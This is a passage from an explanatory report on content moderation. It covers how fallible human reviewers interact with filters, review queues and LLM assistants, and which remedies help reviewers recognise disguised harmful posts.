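
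How a platform combines reviewers' verdicts also matters. If two reviewers had to agree before removing a post, and their errors were independent, they would remove only 54 of the 600, and 846 posts in total would stay up. *FAST²* (2017), on screening research papers for literature reviews, describes a common compromise in which two people judge each paper and a third decides when they disagree. This at least doubles the work. In the example, it would also leave 770 posts up, 50 more than a single reviewer would, because most reviewers are wrong about most of the posts.

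Letting either reviewer remove a post avoids that problem but produces more false alarms. If each wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts, two independent reviewers will together remove almost 10%. However their verdicts are combined, the reviewers can't remove the 300 posts that the filter never escalated.

### When is a post worth a reviewer's time?

Research on "learning to defer" studies when software should decide a case itself and when it should hand it to a person. Lykouris and Weng add a queue, so sending one post to a reviewer delays others. Their model is the most complete mathematical account of the arrangement described here, so it helps show what depends on the reviewer being right.

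In the model, each post has a type, which represents everything the software can detect about it. Each post also has a true level of harm, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is healthy. The software is given or learns how harm varies within a type, but it can't measure the harm of an individual post. A post does this harm or good in every period of its lifetime, which is the time during which people view it.

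The software first removes the post if the average harm of its type is positive and otherwise leaves it up. Some of these decisions will be wrong. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of all text posts have a harm of +1 and half have −1, so either decision has an expected loss of 0.5 per period. Videos are harmful 95% of the time, so removing them all has an expected loss of only 0.05.

The software then decides whether to escalate the post as well. It does so if

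β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k(t)

Here r_k is the expected loss per period from an unreviewed post of type k, ℓ_k is the post's lifetime, and Q_k(t) is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The software escalates a post when β times the expected loss without a review is at least the length of the queue the post would join. The queue length represents the delay that one more post would cause. The factor β is 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime.

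In one of their simulations, text posts last 10,000 periods and videos last 1,000, which makes β about 0.007. If the harmfulness of each type were already known, the left-hand side would be about 35 for text and 0.35 for video. The software would keep escalating text posts until more than 35 were waiting, but would escalate a video only if no other video was waiting. Reviewers take the next post from the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can review each type.

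Lykouris and Weng measure performance by average regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised system that has the same reviewers but in which posts do no harm while they wait. For a fixed number of post types and a fixed window over which the ideal system can shift its reviewing capacity, their rule's regret grows at most in proportion to √ℓ_max, where ℓ_max is the longest time a post can live. Sending reviewers every post, sending them none, or using fixed thresholds can each produce regret proportional to ℓ_max in the worst case. If posts lived 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit for their rule would rise tenfold, while the worst case for these simpler rules would rise a hundredfold. They also prove that, in some settings, no policy in a broad class can improve on square-root growth.

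The example of sending every post to a human reviewer shows why the simpler policies fail. One post arrives each period, and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. After 1,000 periods, about 500 posts are waiting, and a post with a lifetime of 100 periods will have lost its audience long before anyone reviews it.

The model also simplifies by treating a post's harm as constant throughout its lifetime. Gocmen and colleagues point out that the harm from waiting grows with the number of views, which nobody knows in advance.

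### If the reviewer gets it wrong

The theorem assumes that a reviewer who opens a post sees its true harm. Lykouris and Weng list imperfect reviewers as an open question.

Half of their text posts are harmful, so a perfect reviewer prevents the whole expected loss of 0.5 per period. A reviewer who misses 70% of the harmful posts and wrongly removes 5% of the harmless ones leaves a loss of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.375. The review therefore prevents a loss of only 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 used in the rule. The software would keep escalating text posts with 35 waiting, although the real benefit would justify a queue of only about eight.

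Review can even make things worse. Suppose 80% of posts of a certain type are harmful. If the filter removes every post of that type, the expected loss is 0.2 per post. If it also sends them to the same reviewer, who restores every post that looks harmless, 70% of the harmful posts return and 5% of the harmless ones stay down, so the loss rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.57. At this false alarm rate, review helps only if the reviewer misses fewer than about 24% of the violations.

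A natural correction is to subtract e_k, the loss that remains after a review:

β × (r_k − e_k) × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k(t)

The original proof doesn't cover this version, which is also hard to use because e_k depends on how often reviewers miss that type of violation. If the platform estimates e_k to be close to zero, as it may for disguised posts, it ends up with the original rule.

### Measures that assume a perfect reviewer

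The same assumption appears in some of the measures that researchers use to compare moderation systems. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, wanted to measure how well software and moderators do together when moderators can review only a limited share of comments. They simulated an "oracle" moderator who labels every comment correctly. The accuracy of the combined system is then

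accuracy of the software + α × RE(α)

where α is the share of comments that the moderator reviews, and RE, the review efficiency, is the share of those that the software would have got wrong. For example, suppose the software is right about 95% of comments, the moderator reviews 10%, and the software was wrong about 30% of these. The combined accuracy is 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 98%.

For a fallible moderator, the formula needs two more quantities: the share of the software's errors that the moderator corrects, g, and the share of its correct decisions that the moderator spoils, b. The gain becomes

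α × (RE × g − (1 − RE) × b)

If the moderator corrects 30% of the software's wrong decisions and overturns 5% of its correct ones, the combined accuracy is about 95.6%. If the moderator overturns 20% of the correct ones, the combined accuracy falls to 94.5%, slightly worse than the software alone.

Kivlichan and colleagues used their measures to compare two ways of choosing comments for review. One sends moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores, and the other sends those with scores closest to 0.5, where the software's predictions are least certain. They trained the software on 200,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and also tested it on a million later comments from news sites, which included more new words and altered spellings. With all the software they tried, the combined system performed better when moderators reviewed the uncertain comments, and review efficiency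 rose by more than 30 percentage points. Changing how comments were chosen helped more than changing the software. But when moderators could review a large share of the comments, sending those with the highest toxicity scores corrected more errors per review.

That result is useful if moderators are right. But Kivlichan and colleagues also explain that software can be uncertain either because it hasn't seen enough similar comments, for instance when a word is new, or because the people who labelled the training data disagreed about comments like this one. A moderator who knows the new word can settle the first kind of case. Where labellers disagreed, the next moderator is likely to find the comment just as unclear, so a method that selects uncertain comments for review may send moderators many of the ones they are worst at judging. The experiments were entirely computational, and Kivlichan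 and colleagues leave tests with real moderators to future work.

Facebook's queue simulator has a related weakness. Makhijani and colleagues replay past review jobs using what they call "actual labels", which presumably come from earlier verdicts. They value a review by the bad experiences it prevents relative to the time it takes. If a reviewer wrongly cleared a post last year, the simulation treats that post as harmless. Hiring someone who would have recognised it would therefore appear to add cost without preventing any bad experiences.

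### Wrong verdicts as training data

Reviewers decide what happens to a post, and they also label it for the software, because platforms use their verdicts to train filters. Lykouris and Weng ask whether platforms should separate these two jobs, but they don't answer the question.

Wrong labels spread when the filter is trained on reviewers' verdicts. Suppose the filter can't distinguish the 600 disguised posts it escalated from 600 harmless ones, and reviewers rightly clear all the harmless ones. Reviewers mark 180 of the 1,200 posts as violating. Half of the posts really broke the rule, but a filter trained on these verdicts will learn that only 15% of such posts do. Because 15% is below the bottom threshold of 0.30, the filter will stop escalating them. If the same people upload the same mix again, 900 of their 1,000 posts will stay up, instead of 720.

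Meanwhile, the platform's daily figures will look better. The review queue will be 1,200 posts shorter, so reviewers will reach the rest sooner.

A real filter wouldn't change this fast, since it learns from far more than one month of verdicts and can pick up details that separate the disguised posts from the harmless ones. A disguise that changes every month also gives the filter less to learn from, whether the reviewers' verdicts are right or wrong. When reviewers are right, the same process can help the filter catch many similar posts from one correct verdict.

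Random mistakes by reviewers do much less damage to the filter than mistakes caused by a disguise. Suppose 60% of posts of some type are harmful, and reviewers miss 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly remove 5% of the harmless ones. They will mark 56% of the posts as harmful, so the filter still learns that most are harmful. If a disguise raises the miss rate to 70%, reviewers will mark only 20% as harmful, and the filter will learn to leave such posts up.

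Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this, because they only make the software's wrong estimate more certain. Lykouris and Weng designed part of their algorithm for the opposite problem, a lack of verdicts. In an example much like the one above, text posts always have the longer queue, so reviewers almost certainly never get to a video. The software gets no verdicts on videos and leaves them all up, although 95% are harmful. To prevent this, the algorithm reserves one priority place for a post from a type whose harmfulness is still uncertain.

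If posts are disguised, this reserved place would produce more verdicts that are wrong. In the 60% example, if harmful posts count as +1 and harmless ones as −1, the true average is +0.2 per post, but the average estimated from the verdicts is −0.6. With the settings from one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, about 250 verdicts would be enough for the algorithm to treat the matter as settled and stop using the reserved place for these posts.

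*FAST²* warns that people screening scientific papers also make mistakes that can mislead the software that learns from their decisions. It cites an estimate that a human reviewer achieves about 70% recall and 70% precision. It notes that a majority vote corrects errors before the software learns from them, while rechecking later takes less work but lets the software learn from the errors in the meantime.

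### Models in which people make mistakes

Some researchers account for human error in their models. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) consider a "closed" system, in which the people who judge the hard cases also supply the training labels and nobody provides the true answers. They show that such a system can still become fair and accurate if it starts with rough information about which people suit which cases.

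Matching posts to reviewers works well for coded language. If a platform knows that a reviewer grew up with a certain slang, it can send that reviewer the posts that use it, and the filter will then learn from better labels. But the platform has to suspect that a post uses the slang before it can match the post to the reviewer, and matching can't help if no reviewer knows the code.

In other models, a person's accuracy changes over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates people who improve as they warm up, then get worse as they handle more cases. Cases that the software decides don't tire them, so there is a reason to save people for the cases where they are most useful. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a system that takes over more cases when an expert seems to have become less reliable. Its experiments include hate speech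 data, but the experts are simulated, and the paper stresses that nobody has validated the method with real moderators. It also warns that records of when each person was right could be used to monitor workers.

Those records are also the weak point against disguised content, because somebody has to decide which verdicts were right. If the platform compares each reviewer with their colleagues, the one person who understands a coded phrase will keep disagreeing with everyone else. The system may then rate that person as unreliable and send them fewer such posts.

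Makhijani and colleagues mention CLARA, a statistical system at Facebook that uses reviewers' decisions to estimate both how much content breaks the rules and how often reviewers make each kind of error. Combining several verdicts in this way can correct individual slips, but a mistake that every reviewer makes would be much harder to detect because it leaves no disagreement in the data.

### When too much arrives at once

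Queue flooding, like disguise, can weaken human review. It means filling a review queue with items that take up reviewers' time, such as large numbers of borderline posts or harmless posts that people have falsely reported. It can also happen by accident, as it nearly did when a viral meme produced a million reports in one day. Separate reports of one post can create separate review jobs, so the number of jobs can grow faster than the number of posts.

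A small increase in work can cause a large delay when reviewers are already busy. In an example from Makhijani and colleagues, reviewers have 1,660 hours available, and reassigning work raises their workload by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. The average time between a job's arrival and its verdict then rises from about three minutes to more than 22. The data are simulated, so the exact times mean little.

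The jump is about as large as queueing theory predicts. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time to finish a job is inversely proportional to the share of capacity that is spare. Spare time in the example falls from 59 hours to seven, so jobs should take about eight times as long. In the simulation, they took about seven times as long.

When more work arrives each day than reviewers have time to do, the backlog keeps growing. If they have 1,000 hours a day and 1,100 hours of work arrive, it grows by 100 hours every day. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models software whose reliability declines over time, finds a similar limit, beyond which no policy for sharing work between software and people can maintain safety standards without queues that grow indefinitely.

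The platform then has to review fewer posts or spend less time on each. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) models the first option, in which the filter holds back more items before they reach a person. This requires fewer reviewers but increases misses. Lykouris and Weng's rule also escalates fewer posts as a queue grows. With the numbers used earlier, once 36 text posts are waiting, the software's decision stands for the next one. This limits the delay, but real violations of the type flooding the queue also go unreviewed.

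If the platform keeps reviewing everything, a flood that doubles the number of posts halves the time reviewers have for each, and they will miss some disguises they would otherwise have recognized. If the extra posts are harmless, violations also become rarer in the queue, which may make reviewers more reluctant to flag anything.

Even without a time limit, careful review causes more delay when the queue is long. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models teams that check AI-generated drafts, explains that time spent on one item delays every other item waiting for attention. If 200 posts are waiting for the same reviewer, two extra minutes on a puzzling caption add 400 minutes to their combined waiting time. A manager who looks mainly at delays would see those two minutes as a problem.

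The same model includes rework, or tasks that come back because somebody handled them badly the first time. These add to the queue even if no new work arrives. In moderation, this may happen when users keep reporting a violating post that a reviewer has cleared. Automatically closing repeat reports saves time, but when Meta's system did this with the Knin cartoon, the reviewers' mistake became harder to correct.

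There seems to be no well-documented case of someone flooding a review queue to get a disguised post past reviewers. Platforms can group duplicate reports and put the most severe items first, and a sudden jump in reports is easy to notice. Flooding would mainly help a post whose disguise reviewers could see through with enough time, and would make little difference to one they would miss anyway.

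## What helps reviewers recognise disguised material?

A long queue leaves reviewers less time for each post, so one way to help them is to remove harmless posts. Google tried this on a live queue of user reports, in one of two pilots that Thomas and colleagues describe. Other remedies change what reviewers see, who does the reviewing, or how a platform finds out what it missed. Hardly any of the tests used disguised content, so most of the evidence below is indirect.

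### Taking harmless reports out of the queue

Google's queue covered more than 20 policies, and about 90% of the user reports in it were wrong. Over 30 days, an LLM judged a random sample of 2,700 reported items in English, while people reviewed the same items as usual. The LLM's answers did not affect what happened to the items. Discarding those it rated least likely to break a rule could have removed 41.5% of the reviewers' work while still passing on 95.1% of the violations.

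Google did this partly by giving the LLM simplified, overly broad rules. For example, a ban on demeaning people because of their race might become a ban on mentioning anyone's race. False alarms do little harm at this stage, because a person reviews everything the LLM passes on.

If a tenth of the sample broke a rule, the LLM would have discarded about 1,120 items, including 13 violations. Violations would have made up 16% of the remaining queue instead of 10%, which might slightly reduce reviewers' tendency to miss rare targets.

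However, Google measured recall against its reviewers' own verdicts. A disguised post that the reviewers cleared counted as harmless, so the LLM could discard it without lowering the 95.1% recall. The pilot is good evidence that an LLM can save reviewers time, but whether they recognised more disguises would depend on how they used it. The pilot used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, so a current model would probably filter better.

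### Pointing to the suspicious part

In the other pilot, the LLM picked out the words that best explained its verdict, and the review tool highlighted them. Reviewers' recall was 9 percentage points higher and their precision 11 points higher than in the two weeks before, and they took about as long.

These are large gains, but the only reviewers who took part had volunteered for the feature, and they judged just over 500 items in each period. No similar group worked without highlights during the same two weeks, so easier posts, or extra effort from people who knew they were trying something new, could explain some of the improvement.

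Highlighting should help most when a reviewer might overlook an offensive phrase in a long comment. It can help with coded language only if the LLM detects the code. In a separate comparison of LLM and reviewer verdicts, the LLM flagged a friendly-looking comment containing "88", a Nazi reference that the reviewer may have missed. But it missed a comment in which a word for underwear probably stood in for a slur.

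*A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Beutel, Koes and colleagues, 2022) describes software that estimates whether each short segment of a video breaks a particular rule, then shows reviewers the likely violations to accept or reject. With these hints, reviewers made better decisions and marked violations more precisely in about the same time. Their corrections also improved the software's later hints, although a violation that both the software and the reviewer missed would train the software incorrectly.

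Highlights may also keep reviewers alert. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a small test in which one reviewer checked the same AI-generated product advertisements with and without an AI's findings, looking for scenes that showed the product wrongly. Without the findings, the reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but only 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the share marked stayed between 50% and 61%. But nobody established which marks were right, so the findings may have kept the reviewer attentive or just led them to agree with the AI.

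### When the machine highlights nothing

People who get used to accurate warnings may search less carefully when there is no warning. This over-reliance is a particular danger with disguised content, because a post that fools the software will have nothing highlighted and may look safer than it would have without the software.

The clearest experiments come from medicine. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, first alone and then in three sessions with what they believed were real AI results. The researchers had chosen the results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. In four cases, the X-ray was labelled normal although the patient had lung cancer. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when working alone, but between 20.7% and 33.0% after seeing the incorrect results.

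The exact rates are uncertain because only five radiologists' results counted, giving 20 judgements on those four cancers in each session, but the direction fits other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell even among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%, and it fell further among inexperienced readers, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

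False reassurance can cause a miss only if the reviewer would otherwise have caught the violation, so it would make little difference when the disguise is perfect. The posts most at risk are those that a careful reviewer would have found slightly odd.

A tool can improve reviewers' overall results while making them worse at recognising disguises. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 85% of plain violations and 30% of disguised ones. The tool highlights something in 90% of the plain violations, and reviewers catch 98% of those and 60% of the rest. It highlights something in only 25% of the disguised ones, and reviewers catch 80% of those but just 10% of the rest. If a tenth of all violations are disguised, the results are:

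| | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain violations caught | 85% | 94% |
| Disguised violations caught | 30% | 27.5% |
| All violations caught | 79.5% | 87.5% |

With these invented numbers, overall recall rises by 8 points, close to the 9 in Google's pilot, even though reviewers catch fewer disguised posts. A platform would notice that drop only if it measured disguised posts separately.

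### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The design of the tool affects how much people rely on it. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, ran four experiments in which a total of 152 students looked for rare cancers in mammograms with help from an imperfect aid. The students relied on the aid more when it gave a message on every image than when it gave one only for suspected cancers. They missed the fewest cancers when the aid gave the message "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and no message on the others. By analogy, a review tool should avoid telling reviewers that it found no violation.

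Warning people that the aid makes mistakes can also help. According to Patterson and Kunar, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that people searched more thoroughly when told that the aid was less accurate.

Reviewers could also judge an item before seeing the software's marks. In an experiment with 20 students, Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed 21% of targets when they saw the marks afterwards, compared with 29% when they saw them straight away. The benefit came from images where the aid had marked the wrong place. The order made no significant difference when the aid had marked nothing, as would happen with a disguised post that fools the software.

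A tool can also give reviewers information and leave the judgement to them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with online workers who checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this, and the main comparison covered 280 sentences that the second AI was unsure about.

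When the AI's hidden verdict was right, workers who saw only the search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, no worse than the 61.5% for people without help. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

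The equivalent evidence for a reviewer might be the account's earlier posts, the comment a user was replying to, or a note on what a phrase means in a particular community. For the Polish post about curtains, a note identifying the colours as those of the transgender flag would have given the reviewer the missing fact without recommending a decision. This would probably help with disguises, but Jain and colleagues tested fact-checking, where the evidence could be found with a web search, and software can't supply the meaning of a code that nobody outside the group has written down.

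The benefit also faded with practice. By a later round, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer helped workers with the difficult sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. Professional reviewers have far more practice than these workers, so a tool that helps new staff may hinder experienced ones. Explanations can still save time. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) finds that structured explanations make professional moderators faster, but it also cites evidence that wrong explanations can change people's minds about a post.

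### Second opinions where people are likely to disagree

Having several people review every post takes too much work, so *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system that chooses which cases to send to a panel. It learns from the past decisions of a Reddit community's volunteer moderators to predict how each would judge a new comment, and it recommends a panel when they seem likely to disagree. Panel members can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own.

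The most effective rule in the simulations compares the moderator's decision with the predicted majority. Let h be 1 if the moderator removes the comment and 0 if they leave it up, and let M be the predicted share of moderators who would remove it. A case's priority for a panel is then

|h − M|

If the system predicts that 90% of moderators would remove a comment but the moderator leaves it up, the priority is 0.9. A second person then judges the comment, and if the two disagree, a third decides.

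Koshy and colleagues first tested this on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. Sending just over 30% of cases to a panel matched the majority view about as often as sending all of them. With a smaller set of comments and a real Reddit rule, about 60% had to go to a panel to achieve this. Prioritising comments that would split the moderators evenly barely helped, because an extra vote on such a comment is almost as likely to support the minority as the majority.

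This method can make disguised content harder to recognise because it treats the majority view as correct. Suppose a comment uses a code that one moderator in ten understands. If a moderator who doesn't know the code clears the comment, the priority is 0.1 and no panel meets. If a moderator who knows the code removes it, the priority is 0.9, and a panel meets and will probably restore the comment by two votes to one.

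Six Reddit moderators tried the system on real cases. They often started a panel when they were unsure or disagreed with the prediction, and four also took a prediction that agreed with them as a reason not to start one. For disguised content, that agreement could give moderators the same kind of false reassurance that misled the radiologists. A moderator interviewed earlier in the project suggested drawing panels from a related community. That might bring in people with different knowledge, but Koshy and colleagues didn't test it.

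An LLM can also give the second opinion. When Thomas and colleagues compared their LLM's verdicts with those of Google's reviewers, the two disagreed 7.4% of the time. The researchers examined 100 disagreements for each of four policies and agreed with the LLM in 34% to 49% of cases, depending on the policy, and with the reviewers in 43% to 52%. Although the researchers were not trained reviewers, these disagreements seem to be a good place to look for errors. Comparing verdicts does not reveal cases where the material deceives both the LLM and the reviewer.

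When a reviewer and an LLM disagree, the person who settles it may favour one source over the other. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a study that labelled claims in hate speech, the person settling disagreements saw both labels in random order without knowing which came from the LLM, and could reject both. A platform could easily do the same.

### People who know what the reviewer doesn't

Reviewers who share the audience's language and culture can supply knowledge that other moderators lack. In the tests with teenage slang, young users recognised harm far more often than professional moderators, which suggests how much this could help. But a platform needs enough of these reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that, at the staffing levels reported for each language, moderators could meaningfully reduce exposure to hateful tweets in English,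 French and German, but that Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators would achieve high levels of protection in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many.

Reviewers who speak the language can still miss disguised material, as the Croatian-speaking reviewers of the Knin cartoon did. Specialists who follow a particular conflict, drug market or extremist movement can recognise references that most speakers of the language miss, but they are scarce and usually see only what somebody sends them. None of the reviewers who cleared the cartoon escalated it to Meta's specialists. If a platform escalates posts only when reviewers feel unsure, its specialists will not see the most convincing disguises. The platform could also send specialists posts that reviewers cleared despite many user reports, along with a small random selection from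 each region.

Outside organisations may have knowledge that a platform can't easily hire. Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can give expert organisations the status of "trusted flagger", and platforms must then give priority to their reports of illegal content. An eating disorder charity, for example, might understand the video of the empty bowl at once, but the scheme would cover its report only if the video was illegal.

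A trusted flagger brings a post to the platform's attention and can explain what it means. The explanation matters at least as much as the priority the report gets, because a reviewer who sees the post sooner but without an explanation will still see the same harmless bowl. Outside tips have exposed scam networks using Meta's and OpenAI's services, but these individual successes don't show how often platforms act correctly on such reports. Outside experts can also be wrong or have an agenda, so the platform still has to check their evidence. Under the Act, regulators can suspend or withdraw trusted flagger status from organisations that submit too many inaccurate reports.

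### Planted tests

A platform can place items with known answers in the ordinary queue and check how many of them reviewers judge correctly. This measures recall directly, without waiting for complaints about missed items. The hospital study that slipped known cancers into routine breast screening used this method. Kunar gives its miss rate as 30%, which could not have been calculated from the radiologists' reported cancers alone.

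Planted tests measure how well reviewers catch disguised content only if the test items resemble the disguises people are using now. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of last year's disguises, which their training covered, and 30% of this year's. In a test with 90 old items and 10 new ones, they would catch 84% overall, even though they miss 70% of current disguises. To estimate a catch rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points, a platform would need roughly 80 judgements on current disguises.

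Resemblance also matters if the tests are meant to keep reviewers alert. In the baggage experiments, adding common targets didn't help people find different, rare ones, so planting obvious spam is unlikely to prepare a reviewer for coded hate speech. Planting realistic disguises and explaining the answers afterwards might work better, since short bursts of common targets with feedback did help in those experiments. They also caused more false alarms, so the tests should include innocent uses of the same words and symbols. (The accuracy prompts tested on moderators are a different remedy, aimed at the effect of repeating false claims.)

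To be realistic, a planted test post needs some context, such as a profile, older posts or replies. Without any, it will look like a test, and reviewers may examine it more carefully than usual. People from the intended audience should confirm that they understand the disguise. Tests can only include disguises that somebody has already discovered, so a perfect score doesn't show that reviewers would recognise unknown ones.

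### Rechecking released posts

Random checks can find disguises that nobody at the platform knows about. Staff draw a sample from everything the platform left up, including posts that no reviewer saw, and give it to people with more time, context or knowledge than a first reviewer has. The aim is to find mistakes about posts that stayed the same, whereas the repeat checks of advertisements are meant to find pages that have changed.

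Discovering a disguise takes far fewer checks than measuring how common it is, because one recognised example is enough to start an investigation. If a disguise appears in a share s of released posts, and the person checking recognises it with probability r, the chance of finding at least one example in n checks is

1 − (1 − s × r)ⁿ

If a disguise appears in one released post in 10,000 and ordinary reviewers recognise it a tenth of the time, 30,000 checks have about a 26% chance of finding it. If people from the community recognise it nine times in ten, the same number of checks has about a 93% chance. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take 250 hours. A large platform could easily staff that, but it would need reviewers with knowledge that its ordinary reviewers lack.

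The people doing the checks should not see the original verdict or an AI's suggestion. In an experiment with 410 online workers, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that an LLM's suggestions pulled the workers' labels towards its own, made the workers more confident and saved them no time. When the researchers used those labels to test LLMs, the LLMs appeared to perform much better than they did against labels from unaided people. A platform that tests its software against such labels would partly be comparing the software with itself.

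### Learning from a confirmed miss

When somebody finds a disguised post that a reviewer cleared, the team has to remove it and work out why the reviewer missed it, because the cause determines the remedy. If the reviewer didn't know a phrase, the team can explain it to other reviewers. If a reply made no sense without the post above it, the review screen needs to show both. If reviewers applied a rule too literally, as they seem to have done in the Knin case, the guidance needs to be clearer.

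The team can then search for similar posts that reviewers cleared earlier. Correcting those verdicts removes the harmful posts and keeps the automated filter from learning that such material is harmless. The team may also need to check related accounts.

Confirmed misses can also help an LLM keep up with new codes. Thomas and colleagues tested software that shows the LLM similar comments people have already judged, along with their verdicts. For each comment under review, it finds the five most similar, three violating and two harmless. Compared with five examples chosen by hand, this changed the larger model's accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.9 percentage points, depending on the policy. They suggest that fresh examples could teach an LLM about a new hate term that appears in neither its training data nor the written policy.

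The examples need correct verdicts. When the researchers deliberately reversed one of the five verdicts, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.9% on hate speech and from 98.2% to 94.0% on election misinformation. Past verdicts on a disguise that reviewers usually miss will mostly be wrong, so a platform should use only examples that someone with the relevant knowledge has confirmed.

### Judging what a message does

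Lists of codes go out of date, so reviewers would benefit from looking for something that changes less. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, propose judging messages by the behaviour they contain, such as asking for secrecy, demanding money or isolating someone from friends. They argue that these behaviours exist in every language, though the words for them vary. They write about automated systems, but a platform could train reviewers to look for the same behaviours.

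An unknown adult might tell a 13-year-old "don't tell your mum about our chats" to groom the child, while an older sibling might send the same message about a surprise present. Reviewers can only tell which it is from the sender and the rest of the conversation.

Sabadin and colleagues hypothesise that a system that judges behaviour will separate harmful messages from harmless lookalikes about as well as an individual native speaker does. They also hypothesise that, among systems that do this well, those that judge behaviour will vary less between languages than those that judge wording. They have tested neither hypothesis, because they know of no public set of matched examples for grooming, coercion or scams in any language. Their experiments on five existing systems show only that none matches native speakers overall, with the systems falling short in 51 of 55 combinations of system and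 language. Two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, so an independent test would be valuable.

The proposal seems most promising for scams and grooming, where the harmful request eventually has to appear in the conversation. It would help less with the sale post from the beginning, because offering something for sale is ordinary behaviour and the reviewer still has to know what the goods are. It also requires reviewers to see more of people's private conversations.

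### Remedies by the difference they close

| Difference | Remedy | Best evidence so far | Main weakness with disguised content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Regional and specialist reviewers | Tests of who understands slang, and staffing estimates | Somebody has to send them the post |
| Knowledge | Trusted outside flaggers | Individual cases that began with an outside tip | The explanation may not reach the reviewer |
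| Knowledge | Examples from confirmed misses | Tests of an LLM on past comments | Wrong verdicts make the examples misleading |
| Context | Evidence shown beside the post | Fact-checking experiments | The benefit faded with practice |
| Context | Judging behaviour instead of vocabulary | None yet, as the hypotheses are untested | Reviewers need to see the conversation |
| Attention | Removing harmless reports from the queue | Google's pilot on 2,700 items | The LLM may discard disguised posts too |
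| Attention | Highlighting suspicious words or scenes | Google's before-and-after pilot | A post with no highlights may look safe |
| Attention | Planted tests | Known cancers added to routine screening | Old disguises give a false picture |
| Shared error | Panels and second opinions | Simulations and a trial with six moderators | The majority can outvote the person who understands |
| Shared error | Random checks by people with different knowledge | Calculation only | Each discovery may take thousands of checks |

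## Would AI reviewers do better than people?

Most of the remedies above rely on a person to make the final decision, but large platforms are increasingly using LLMs instead. TikTok reported 41% fewer reviewers in the EU for the first half of 2026 than in October 2024. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those vendors.

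According to a Financial Times report cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June. Meta wants to automate at least 90% of requests in some categories of violation by the end of the year.

Meta says people will still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled. It thinks AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic material and to areas where offenders constantly change tactics, such as drug sales and scams. Much drug and scam content is disguised, so posts like the sale advertisement are among those Meta most wants AI to review.

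A Reuters investigation in August described a wider plan to replace Meta staff with AI. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May and cancelled a second round planned for November. Meta's own data showed that code changes had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users had risen only 36%. The plan covered staff in general, so it is little evidence about moderation. But the number of verdicts an AI reviewer issues could be just as poor a measure of the harm it prevents as the number of code changes was of what reached users.

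### Meta's figures and its employees' account

Meta says its latest tests found that the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré also cites a Guardian report published on 25 November, in which Meta employees described understaffed teams and AI that has trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They said the AI also removes posts it shouldn't, and that users now find it harder to get such mistakes corrected.

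Some Meta employees had similar worries in June. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* also reports a complaint that Meta doesn't measure the models' performance adequately. Meta denies this.

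Meta and its employees could both be right. Meta's percentages are relative, and it has not published the counts behind them. Suppose reviewers and an AI each judge the same posts, which include 900 plain violations and 100 disguised ones:

| | Reviewers | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain violations caught | 720 | 815 |
| Disguised violations caught | 30 | 10 |
| All violations caught | 750 | 825 |
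| Harmless posts wrongly removed | 250 | 260 |
| All mistakes | 500 | 435 |

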